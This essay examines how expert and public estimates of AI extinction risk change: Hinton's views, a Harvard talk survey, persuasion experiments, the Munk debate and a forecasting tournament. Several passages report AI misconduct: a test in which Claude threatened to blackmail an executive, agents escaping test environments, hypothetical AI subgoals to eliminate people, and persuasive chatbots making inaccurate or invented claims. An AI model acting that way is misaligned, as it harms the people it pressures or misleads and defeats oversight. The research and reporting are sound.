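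Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind was also about capabilities. In a 2023 interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said, "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. According to MIT Sloan, he had long believed that computer models were weaker than the brain. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* links his new view to the progress of the previous five years. It also reports that he cut his estimate of how long AI would take to outsmart people from as much as 50 years to between 5 and 20.

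Theory played a part too. Bengio credits Hinton with the argument that machines which match human intelligence will soon exceed it, because computers can share what they learn many orders of magnitude faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits per second. That argument doesn't depend on how good ChatGPT is, though it feels more urgent once machines can hold a conversation. By September 2026, Hinton was also using a version of the instrumental convergence argument. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "may derive subgoals" that lead it to want to get rid of people.

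Hinton and Bengio aren't typical. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, saw the same systems and still puts the risk near zero. AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5% through the year ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Journalists seek out famous scientists who have changed their minds, and they have less reason to write about those whose views stayed the same after GPT-4.

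Hinton's estimate of the probability of catastrophe has changed much less than his timeline. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on his October 2026 interview with the Guardian, says that he first put the chance of catastrophic consequences at about 10% in 2023 and raised it a year later. In the new interview, he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction within the next few decades. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reports from a BBC interview that he used to think such a disaster could happen within 30 to 50 years, and now thinks it could happen within perhaps ten years or less. He also points to recent cases of AI agents breaking out of their test environments, which he says people dismissed as fantasy a few years ago.

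Hinton doesn't treat the figure as a running forecast. If he did, he would probably have changed it more after so much news. He told the BBC that 10% seems reasonable but that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, and told the Guardian that he isn't predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

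## How do public audiences respond to the arguments?

Members of the public usually become somewhat more worried after hearing a case that AI is dangerous, but an opposing case can cancel the effect. Most of them know less about AI than the researchers Gates interviewed, so they have more to learn from a talk but are also less able to spot a bad argument. It is hard to tell from a shift in opinion alone whether an audience has learned something or been persuaded by a bad argument.

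### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin had gathered counterarguments from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to understand human goals, because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

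Of the 89 listeners whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, 29 moved up at least one of the survey's seven probability ranges after the event, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The median rose by 20 points, much more than the mean, because it can only move by a whole range. The median of 89 answers is the 45th in order of size, so it jumps by 20 points once 45 people have chosen 60% or more. If 44 people had already done so before the talk, one more would have been enough. Kestin and Soares calculated the mean from the midpoint of each person's range, which spreads the changes of 35 people over all 89, including the 54 who didn't move. Those 35 rose by about 16 points on average. The share of listeners who put the risk at 40% or more went from 57% to 65%, a net gain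 of about seven people.

This audience was atypical. Its mean estimate before the talk was about three times that of the AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, though the Harvard question asked people to assume that nobody restrains the companies. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched listeners agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who attend a talk about a book with that title may be unusually open to its argument.

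### Newcomers moved most

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One further listener had heard nothing at all about the arguments, and the totals imply that this person moved up too.

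Two explanations fit the pattern in the table. The more obvious one is that newcomers had the most to learn, since someone who has already read the book has already adjusted for its arguments and shouldn't count them again. But newcomers may also be the easiest people to sway, because they don't know the usual objections and can't guess what an advocate has left out.

Kestin and Soares' data suggest that newcomers may have overreacted to one side of a debate whose other side well-read people already knew. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well were neither clearly more nor clearly less worried than people who didn't. After it, the people who knew least tended to be the most worried. If newcomers had only been catching up with the well-read, we might expect the two groups to end up with similar estimates. This evidence is only suggestive, because the correlation was modest (−0.25)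 and the newcomers who chose to attend may differ from the well-read in other ways.

Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, which could also have produced some of the pattern. Listeners who had just changed their minds might conclude that they had known very little beforehand, while those who hadn't might feel they had already heard the arguments. Asking before the event would have avoided this.

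The experts' downward shift deserves little weight. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could engage better with the counterarguments, such as the one about language models. But only two of the ten self-described experts moved, and if two people moved at random, both would go down a quarter of the time.

### Does rising confidence show that people learned?

Listeners' average confidence in their estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The rise was largest, at 0.80, among people with little familiarity. People whose estimates went up tended to report more confidence, with a correlation of 0.29. Kestin and Soares take this as evidence that listeners were updating their beliefs and had gained clarity.

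Persuasion would also raise confidence, just as a good sales pitch makes a customer surer about the product. Rising confidence would favour learning as the explanation only if it were more likely when people learn than when a speaker sways them, and there is no good reason to think so. A newcomer who learned in an hour how much specialists disagree about AI might well become less confident in any particular number. In the experiment by Gehlbach and colleagues, people who had only half the relevant information tended to think they had enough. Confidence at Harvard also rose among people who kept their original estimate, so it isn't a reliable sign that a belief has changed.

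Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the rise in estimates. This compares the split of 29 up and 6 down with what coin tosses would produce. It shows that people weren't answering at random, but not why the estimates rose. Listeners who raised their answers out of politeness could have produced the same split.

The survey was anonymous, which makes politeness a less likely explanation for the rise but doesn't rule it out. There was no comparison group, so some of the rise might have come from spending an hour thinking about AI, whoever the speaker was. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, including them would lower the average rise from 6.4 points to 4.4.

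Nobody surveyed the audience again later to see how much of the effect lasted. The best available guide is a British experiment in a very different setting, political conversations with chatbots, where 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. If the Harvard effect faded at that rate, the average rise would shrink to between 2 and 3 points after a month.

Soares spoke at the event and co-wrote both the book and the study, and his co-author moderated. Both had reason to hope that the event had worked. Nothing suggests that they miscounted, and they list most of the weaknesses above, but their interest may have affected what they emphasised. For example, the abstract reports that the median rose from 50% to 70% but leaves out the mean.

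### What a comparison group changes

Studies without a comparison group can make brief messages look powerful. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot experiment in which people spent an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic AI risk, and 79% then reported being more concerned. At Harvard, an hour with Soares raised the estimates of 33% of participants. The gap more likely reflects how the studies measured change than how well Soares taught. The pilot asked people whether their concern had increased, which encourages them to say yes, whereas the Harvard survey asked for an estimate twice and compared the answers.

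In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a stronger design. They tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change people's views at all, they added a packet of warnings called "Doomsday".

Hou and colleagues randomly assigned 815 Americans without a computer science background to read seven or eight pages. Most read neutral explainers about language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. The other 97 read excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's account of an artificial test in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. They kept only people who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

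The table compares the average changes on five-step answer scales, with the human-like and plain versions of each neutral packet combined.

| View | Warnings | Neutral, language models | Neutral, recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| Safety testing is effective | −0.32 | +0.22 | +0.14 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.35 | −0.72 |

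On the first two questions, people who read the warnings became more negative, while everyone else became slightly more positive. The warnings therefore made a difference of about half a point, which is larger than the before-and-after change among the people who read them.

In the last row, people seem less worried about losing control after reading about rogue AI because Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after the reading. The first set was easy to accept, and included the claim that AI systems can influence people's opinions. The second included the claim that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Agreement dropped in every group, but it dropped least among people who had read the warnings, who finished about 0.2 points more worried than readers of the neutral pages on language models. Without that neutral group, the before-and-after comparison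 would have wrongly suggested that the warnings reduced worry.

The warnings had no clear effect on whom people blamed when AI caused harm, or on whether they expected AI to replace human workers. So people apparently didn't just become gloomier about AI in general. They may, however, have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted on the topics the warnings covered.

Even headlines can have a small effect. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Three groups each saw five headlines with short opening texts, on either existential dangers, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts from real news items in the style of the New York Times, to keep the quality of the writing similar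 across topics.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. On a ten-point scale in the second experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, which is a smaller share of the scale and was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. For the five-point ratings, people were asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so a higher rating may reflect more confidence that AI *could* cause a catastrophe without more confidence that it will.

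Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already causing. They found no consistent evidence for it. In one experiment, people who saw headlines about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the drop didn't recur in a larger experiment. Every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines it had seen.

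Raising someone's estimate of a danger also doesn't necessarily lead them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to produce sustained public action, and that concern grows more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Some of the researchers work for campaigning organisations, so they know the practical problem well but aren't impartial judges of it.

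These experiments assigned messages at random and were far larger than Field's study of AI experts, so they give good evidence that warnings can change public attitudes. But neither Hou and colleagues nor Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to estimate the probability of extinction, so it isn't clear how much those estimates changed.

### When the audience hears both sides

In a 2024 survey, Katja Grace and Nathan Young showed members of the American public arguments for AI risk and asked them to estimate the probability of existential risk. Grace describes the survey in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 570 people took part across four versions. When the arguments came with counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. Without counterarguments, slightly more people raised their estimates than lowered them, and the average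 rise was 1.3%, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an AI-written summary. Whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons also affected their first estimates and how much they changed them.

Grace calls the survey "small and scrappy" and its results very confusing, so the numbers are weak evidence. The direction of the shift is still informative, because it apparently depended on whether people saw the other side's replies. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments, but they came from a moderator whose job included drawing out the speaker's case, and the speaker could answer each one.

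The Munk Debates held a two-sided debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards, while the share that disagreed rose from 33% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) page lists the sceptics as the winners, with a swing of three points.

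The debate's final vote is less reliable than it sounds. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt (2023) explains that the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. The number of people who replied is not publicly known, and the video of the event shows a different result, 61% to 39%. The people who chose to reply probably weren't a random sample of the audience. Even if they were, and there were 500 of them, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, which is larger than the swing.

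Munk Debates announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinion, but that figure is the net swing, and more people may have switched. If 20% had gone from yes to no and 17% from no to yes, the net swing would also be three points, but 37% of the audience would have changed sides. The vote shows only that at least about 3% switched, if the same people voted both times.

The swing could also have come from people switching sides for no good reason. If one person in ten on each side did so, the yes side would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, leaving it with 63.6%, which rounds to the actual result of 64%. The yes side started with about twice as many supporters, so it had about twice as many to lose, and careless or undecided voters would shrink its lead even if neither team's arguments persuaded anyone.

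The result could also reflect real learning. Many people who already believed in the danger would have known Bengio's case and may have been hearing LeCun's for the first time. One commenter under von Wendt's post described the opposite shift, saying he sided with LeCun and Mitchell but moved towards Bengio because the sceptics made only points he already knew. Von Wendt, who admits to a strong bias towards Bengio and Tegmark, suggests instead that the sceptics benefited from familiar appeals, such as the claim that people have always feared new technology. The vote doesn't show which explanation is right. It also can't show changes in strength of belief, because someone whose estimate fell from 90% to 20% could still vote that AI poses an existential threat.

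The debate shows that willingness to change one's mind is a poor predictor of a large shift in opinion. At the start, 92% of the audience said they might be persuaded, but the overall split hardly moved.

### More facts, less accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that packing a message with information makes it more persuasive, which suggests that audiences don't respond only to charm. In three experiments with 76,977 participants, British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared them with a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

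The researchers also varied the chatbot's strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values, or concentrating on facts and evidence. Concentrating on facts worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a chatbot told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than half a point.

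The extra facts were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o focused on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate. With other strategies, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combination |
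|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Accurate claims | 4.7 | 15.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | 0.9 | 6.6 |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. People who talked to the most persuasive chatbots would hear over three times as many true claims as in an average conversation, and about seven times as many false ones.

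The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly. People responded to how much evidence there appeared to be. They didn't discount the false claims, and they could hardly have checked 22 claims in a nine-minute conversation.

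Evidence that people respond to information doesn't establish that they are learning, because the factual claims that change their opinions may be partly false. In earlier work on conspiracy theories, chatbots that offered factual counterevidence lowered people's belief, but the effect disappeared when the chatbots had to argue without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) finds that such conversations reduce false beliefs but don't give people a lasting ability to tell true claims from false ones.

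Unlike estimates of extinction risk, political opinions depend partly on values, so these effects may not be the same size for AI risk. But audiences probably have the same difficulty checking factual claims. A newcomer at a talk on AI can check the reasoning but can't tell whether an experiment the speaker mentions happened as described.

*We've automated x-risk-pilling people* is a forum post by the developer of a chatbot designed to convince people of AI risk. The developer judges the bot's success by the ratings that users choose to leave, with no comparison group, and concedes that people who leave ratings may be unrepresentative. In the discussion of the post, a reader objected to the bot's claims about what machine-learning experts believe. A defender of the bot accepted that it had made up a number, though one similar to the real figures. A user who trusted that number would have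 shifted their view of expert opinion in roughly the right direction, but by luck.

People only partly discount a source they think is biased. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party made the conversation 28% less effective at correcting the misconception. Discounting the chatbot only partly may have been sensible here, because it was correcting real mistakes. But the result suggests that knowing where Soares stood would not have protected the Harvard audience much if his case had been weak.

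### An experiment on newcomers

To find out whether newcomers learn more or are just easier to sway, researchers would need to vary the quality of the argument as well as who hears it. They could recruit people who hadn't chosen to attend anything about AI, first ask how familiar they were with the arguments, and then randomly assign them to one of several talks. One would present the best case for AI risk. Another would have the same length, speaker and number of claims, but include factual errors and steps that don't follow. Worried and sceptical experts would have to agree in advance on which parts were faulty, since they disagree about the conclusion.

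If newcomers learn from arguments, the sound talk should move them much further than the faulty one, but if they are merely easy to sway, both talks should move them about equally. People who know the subject well would make a useful comparison. Those who resisted only the faulty talk would show judgement, while those who resisted both might already have taken the good arguments into account or stopped listening.

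In the control condition of *Just the Facts* (2026), a pair of studies of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, participants talk to the AI about something irrelevant, such as whether cats are better than dogs. This shows how far people's answers drift when nobody has argued with them. Another group reads a single message instead of having a conversation. The researchers tell some participants beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds, and present the exchange to others as a debate. A study of AI risk arguments could use the same conditions to separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of the format and the speaker's known aims.

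The experiment would need about 175 people per talk to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the sound and faulty versions, according to the same formula that showed Field's reading test was too small. The researchers would need to correct the false claims before anyone went home. They could then ask for a final estimate, to see whether the people frightened by the faulty talk lowered their estimates.

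## Did debate bring experts and superforecasters together?

Four months of discussion brought AI experts and superforecasters only slightly closer together. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%.

The audiences at Harvard and in Toronto heard the arguments at a single event, while the tournament's participants could question their opponents for months, had to write down their reasons, and could win money for arguing well. Most of them also knew far more than a newcomer, so a one-sided case should have had less effect on them.

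### Who took part

Of the tournament's 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (In one of the organisers' summaries, these numbers are swapped.) The psychologist Philip Tetlock helped organise the tournament and had run the earlier contests in which the superforecasters earned that title.

To find experts, the organisers wrote to people at universities, companies and think tanks and asked their contacts to spread the word. They also advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The advertisement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

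About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently classified applicants by their publications and careers, and a third settled disagreements, according to the full report as quoted by readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts were a "convenience sample" of those who wanted to take part, and that nobody should treat them as a random draw from their fields.

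Only the AI specialists count as domain experts on AI. The other experts worked on nuclear war, biological threats or climate change, or studied existential risk in general. The organisers picked more people from AI than from climate science because they had more questions about AI, but the AI group was still small. Only 23 of the AI specialists answered the questions about AI in a survey after the tournament, so a few people joining or leaving could have noticeably changed the group's median.

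Selection also affected the superforecasters. Three of them told Karger they wouldn't take part because they didn't think the risks were real. Some of the most worried experts may have stayed away because they were too busy working on the dangers. If both groups had joined, the gap might have been wider.

### Four stages and three kinds of prize

Everyone began by forecasting alone. The organisers then put superforecasters in some teams and experts from all fields in others, and asked them to discuss their forecasts and revise them. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams, so experts and superforecasters argued with each other for the first time. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

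All participants estimated the chances of extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost. They explained their forecasts in writing, producing more than five million words. The organisers had worked on definitions for about six months, and their definition of an existential catastrophe caused by AI ran to about three pages, so different ideas of what p(doom) means can't explain much of the gap.

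For the shorter-run questions, the organisers set aside money to pay the most accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they state what they really believe. To reward persuasion, they had participants vote on which teammates had written the most useful comments and explanations, and paid the winners. This was a sensible way to encourage effort, but a person could have won those votes by expressing what the team already thought, without changing anyone's mind.

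The questions about 2100 needed a different kind of prize.

### How can anyone reward a forecast about 2100?

A forecaster has little reason to work hard for a prize that arrives in 2100, and nobody will be around to pay one for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to pay people now:

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with good records and divide them into two groups that can't see each other's answers.
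2. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group.
3. Once everyone has answered, the organisers compare each prediction with the actual median and pay more to those who came closer.

For example, if the other group's median is 2%, a prediction of 3% has a squared error of 1, and one of 10% has a squared error of 64.

The method should encourage good forecasts because the best way to guess what careful people will conclude is to do the same work yourself. But people can also match each other's answers without any work. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win only if they all give the same number. With no effort they would say zero, after a quick web search 100 million, and after serious modelling 500 million. Any of the three answers can be stable, because if everyone else is going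 to say zero, a forecaster who says 500 million only loses money.

Suppose Anna always does the serious modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the contest does. They can win only by matching her, so they have to do the modelling too. This argument assumes that everyone who works hard expects the others who work hard to reach the same answer. That is reasonable for many questions but doubtful for AI extinction, where careful experts and careful superforecasters gave answers that differed by a factor of about eight.

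The method can also discourage people from saying what they know. A forecaster who expects the other group to be biased has an incentive to copy the bias, and one who has found an obscure article has an incentive to ignore it if the others won't have seen it. Large teams make it less likely that the others will miss the article. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But large teams help more with facts than with an unusual argument, which the others may see and reject.

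Squared errors also create a problem with small probabilities. If the other group's median is 0.38%, a prediction of 0.01% is off by a factor of 38 and a prediction of 2% is off by a factor of about 5, yet the squared error of the 2% prediction is 19 times larger. Forecasters paid under such a rule therefore have hardly any money at stake in distinguishing a risk of 1 in 300 from a risk of 1 in 10,000.

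Reciprocal scoring has some experimental support. The researchers gave 1,500 members of the public questions that would resolve soon. A third received no reward for accuracy, a third earned more for being close to the truth, and a third, under reciprocal scoring, earned more for being close to what superforecasters said. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unrewarded group. This shows that rewarding people for predicting good forecasters' answers can make them try harder, but not that those forecasters are right about 2100. If the forecasters are all wrong by a factor of ten, the best score goes to someone who is wrong by the same amount.

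In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, written before the tournament, the designers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call such scores a "silver standard". They recommend trusting the scores only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or help to predict outcomes that people can check.

For each distant question, participants in the tournament gave their own estimate and predicted how the superforecasters and the experts would answer. They could earn money only for the predictions. The headline figures, including the 3% and the 0.38%, are participants' own estimates, so nobody had a financial reason to get them right.

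The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction risk from every source. Among AI experts, the best-scoring fifth put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole. But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts together. The two groups predicted the experts equally well, so the scores may not show that better judges worry less.

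People also tend to use their own view as a guide to everyone else's. Most estimates of AI extinction risk are low and a few are very high, so anyone with a very high estimate who reasons this way will guess far above the median. People with low estimates would then tend to score better, whether or not their estimates were closer to the truth.

### What the two groups expected

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Which experts |
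|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | AI |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | AI |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% | Nuclear |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | Relevant fields |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | All fields |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | All fields |

These figures are easy to confuse. At one point in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger recalls the estimates for extinction caused by AI as 6% and 1%, but those are the final medians for extinction from any cause.

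If experts simply couldn't handle small probabilities, or superforecasters always gave lower ones, the two groups should have disagreed about natural causes too. Karger suggests that they agreed because millions of years of evidence about asteroids and similar events give everyone a base rate to start from, whereas there is no such record for AI.

In the table, the AI experts' figure for extinction from AI is 25% of their figure for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is 18%. Dividing medians this way isn't strictly valid, but the two groups seem to have had similar views on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone. They disagreed much more about whether AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity.

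The AI experts and superforecasters were also fairly close on how quickly AI would improve. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster expected one by 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050. But the two groups disagreed sharply about the economy. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

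After the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that by 2070 there would be artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour or change the world as much as that would. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the groups fell only from about nine to six, but for extinction by 2200 the medians were 3% and 7%. So the superforecasters' low figures for 2100 seem to come partly from a belief that the danger would take longer to arrive.

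In the written debate, the less worried side argued that progress might stall, that engineers would learn to make AI systems safe, and that governments and companies wouldn't hand control to risky ones. Many also doubted that AI could reduce humanity below 5,000 people, since millions live in remote places and an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. The worried side replied that rapid progress would leave few chances to correct mistakes, and that people would give AI systems power because it would be efficient.

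Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. They may have seen the world as generally fragile, or expected AI to make the other dangers worse.

### Who moved, and how far?

The gap between the two groups more than halved in percentage points but shrank less in odds.

| AI extinction by 2100 | First forecast | Final forecast |
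|---|---|---|
| AI experts' median | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' odds divided by superforecasters' odds | 12.7 | 8.1 |

The experts' odds fell by half and the superforecasters' by about a quarter. If the superforecasters' odds had not changed, the final ratio of the experts' odds to theirs would have been about 6.

The fall in the AI experts' estimates would have required evidence against extinction with a likelihood ratio of about 2, which is modest for four months of argument. That evidence may not have come from the superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that news during the tournament might have reassured the experts, since AI safety was getting more attention. Any fall during the second stage couldn't have come from the superforecasters' arguments, because the experts hadn't met any superforecasters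 yet.

Karger also warns against relying on the statistical test. The convergence is significant at the usual 5% level only if every forecast is independent, but people who spend months on the same team influence each other. The question was also one of the few on which the groups converged. They also moved closer on AI extinction by 2050 and on total extinction risk, but the organisers didn't have enough early forecasts to compare on the shorter-run questions.

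Dropouts could have produced some of the change. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to a reader's comment under the institute's announcement. If the most worried experts were more likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

Karger agrees that the dropout rate was a serious problem for measuring changes, but he thinks the people who left wouldn't have updated much and the final figures are close to what everyone would have said. This is a reasonable defence of the 3% as a summary of what AI experts in the tournament believed, but it gives less reason to think that debate brought the figure down from 6%.

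The organisers' own conclusion was that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

### Were people looking for confirmation?

In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues say this lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians carefully weighing weak evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if participants were "boundedly rational", meaning they had limited time and attention and mostly searched for evidence that supported their existing views. In this account, participants did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where they would not soon be shown to be wrong.

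In support, the article reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

An honest forecaster could also produce the first pattern. If two quantities start at 1, and one doubles every year while the other grows by one unit a year, both reach 2 after the first year. After ten years, the first is 1,024 and the second is only 11. People who expect AI to follow the first path would give ordinary forecasts for next year and alarming ones for 2100, even if they expected someone to check every answer. Karger says in the interview that forecasters at the start of a curve can't easily tell which kind they are on. The institute later scored forecasts on 38 near-term questions and found the two groups about equally accurate overall (*Assessing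 Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

An experiment could separate these explanations. The organisers could tell a random half of the participants that a panel of opponents would publicly question them, a month after forecasting, about the reasons for their 2100 forecasts. If extreme forecasts became milder in that half, lack of accountability would be a good explanation for them. If they stayed the same, the worried participants probably just expect AI to become much more dangerous later.

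Overestimating other people's forecasts is better evidence of poor reasoning, because it was a plain mistake and participants could earn money by avoiding it. It suggests that the most worried people didn't understand how unusual their views were. But they may have made the mistake because they mostly discussed AI with other worried people, and so heard many high estimates without looking for them.

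Neither finding explains why the superforecasters didn't move towards the experts. One reason may be that the briefing material for participants already listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, most of them around 5%, so they learned little from hearing that AI experts in the tournament were at 6%.

Some superforecasters also saw no reason to trust the experts. Karger describes an expert relying on the estimates in Toby Ord's book and a superforecaster dismissing them as "one random philosopher's beliefs". Many superforecasters suspected that the excitement about AI was the same hype that had led to disappointment several times before. Someone who thinks this would see an AI researcher's worry as weak evidence, because researchers were probably just as impressed by their own field during the earlier booms.

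Successful arguments may also have changed estimates only slightly. One of the more worried superforecasters persuaded a colleague that machines might be able to learn about cause and effect, but thought the colleague probably had several similar doubts that the two never discussed. If four independent doubts have each halved someone's estimate, leaving it at 0.5%, removing one doubt raises it only to 1%.

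Confirmation bias probably kept some people from changing their estimates, since it is common and the worried participants did misjudge their opponents. But the tournament doesn't show that it was the main reason estimates changed so little. Even without it, people who started from different assumptions, already knew each other's conclusions, and discussed only a few of their disagreements would have ended up roughly where they began.

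### How good was the debate?

Several participants complained about the quality of the discussion. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one said that the team consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, that many notes seemed hastily written, and that replies often took more than a week, by which time this participant had forgotten the details. One initial forecast about pandemics had taken about 90 minutes. Another participant said they had never had a conversation in a comment thread that changed both people's minds, and kept wanting to set up calls instead.

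Some answers were careless. Participants recalled people who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. A few such answers hardly affect a median, but they suggest that some people weren't paying much attention to anyone's arguments.

The workload made this worse. Three hours a week for 16 weeks would have given a participant 48 hours for the whole tournament. The organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more. Splitting the hours evenly among 15 questions would have allowed a little over three hours for each, including reading, forecasting and writing, which would have left little time to examine why another person thought AI could end humanity.

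Karger replied to Rodriguez and Harris that critics can always say participants should have spent more time, and that these experts and superforecasters had engaged more than those in any earlier study of the subject. He read the discussions as they happened and thought some were excellent, while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. The institute's 2023 project with 22 people was partly a response to this criticism.

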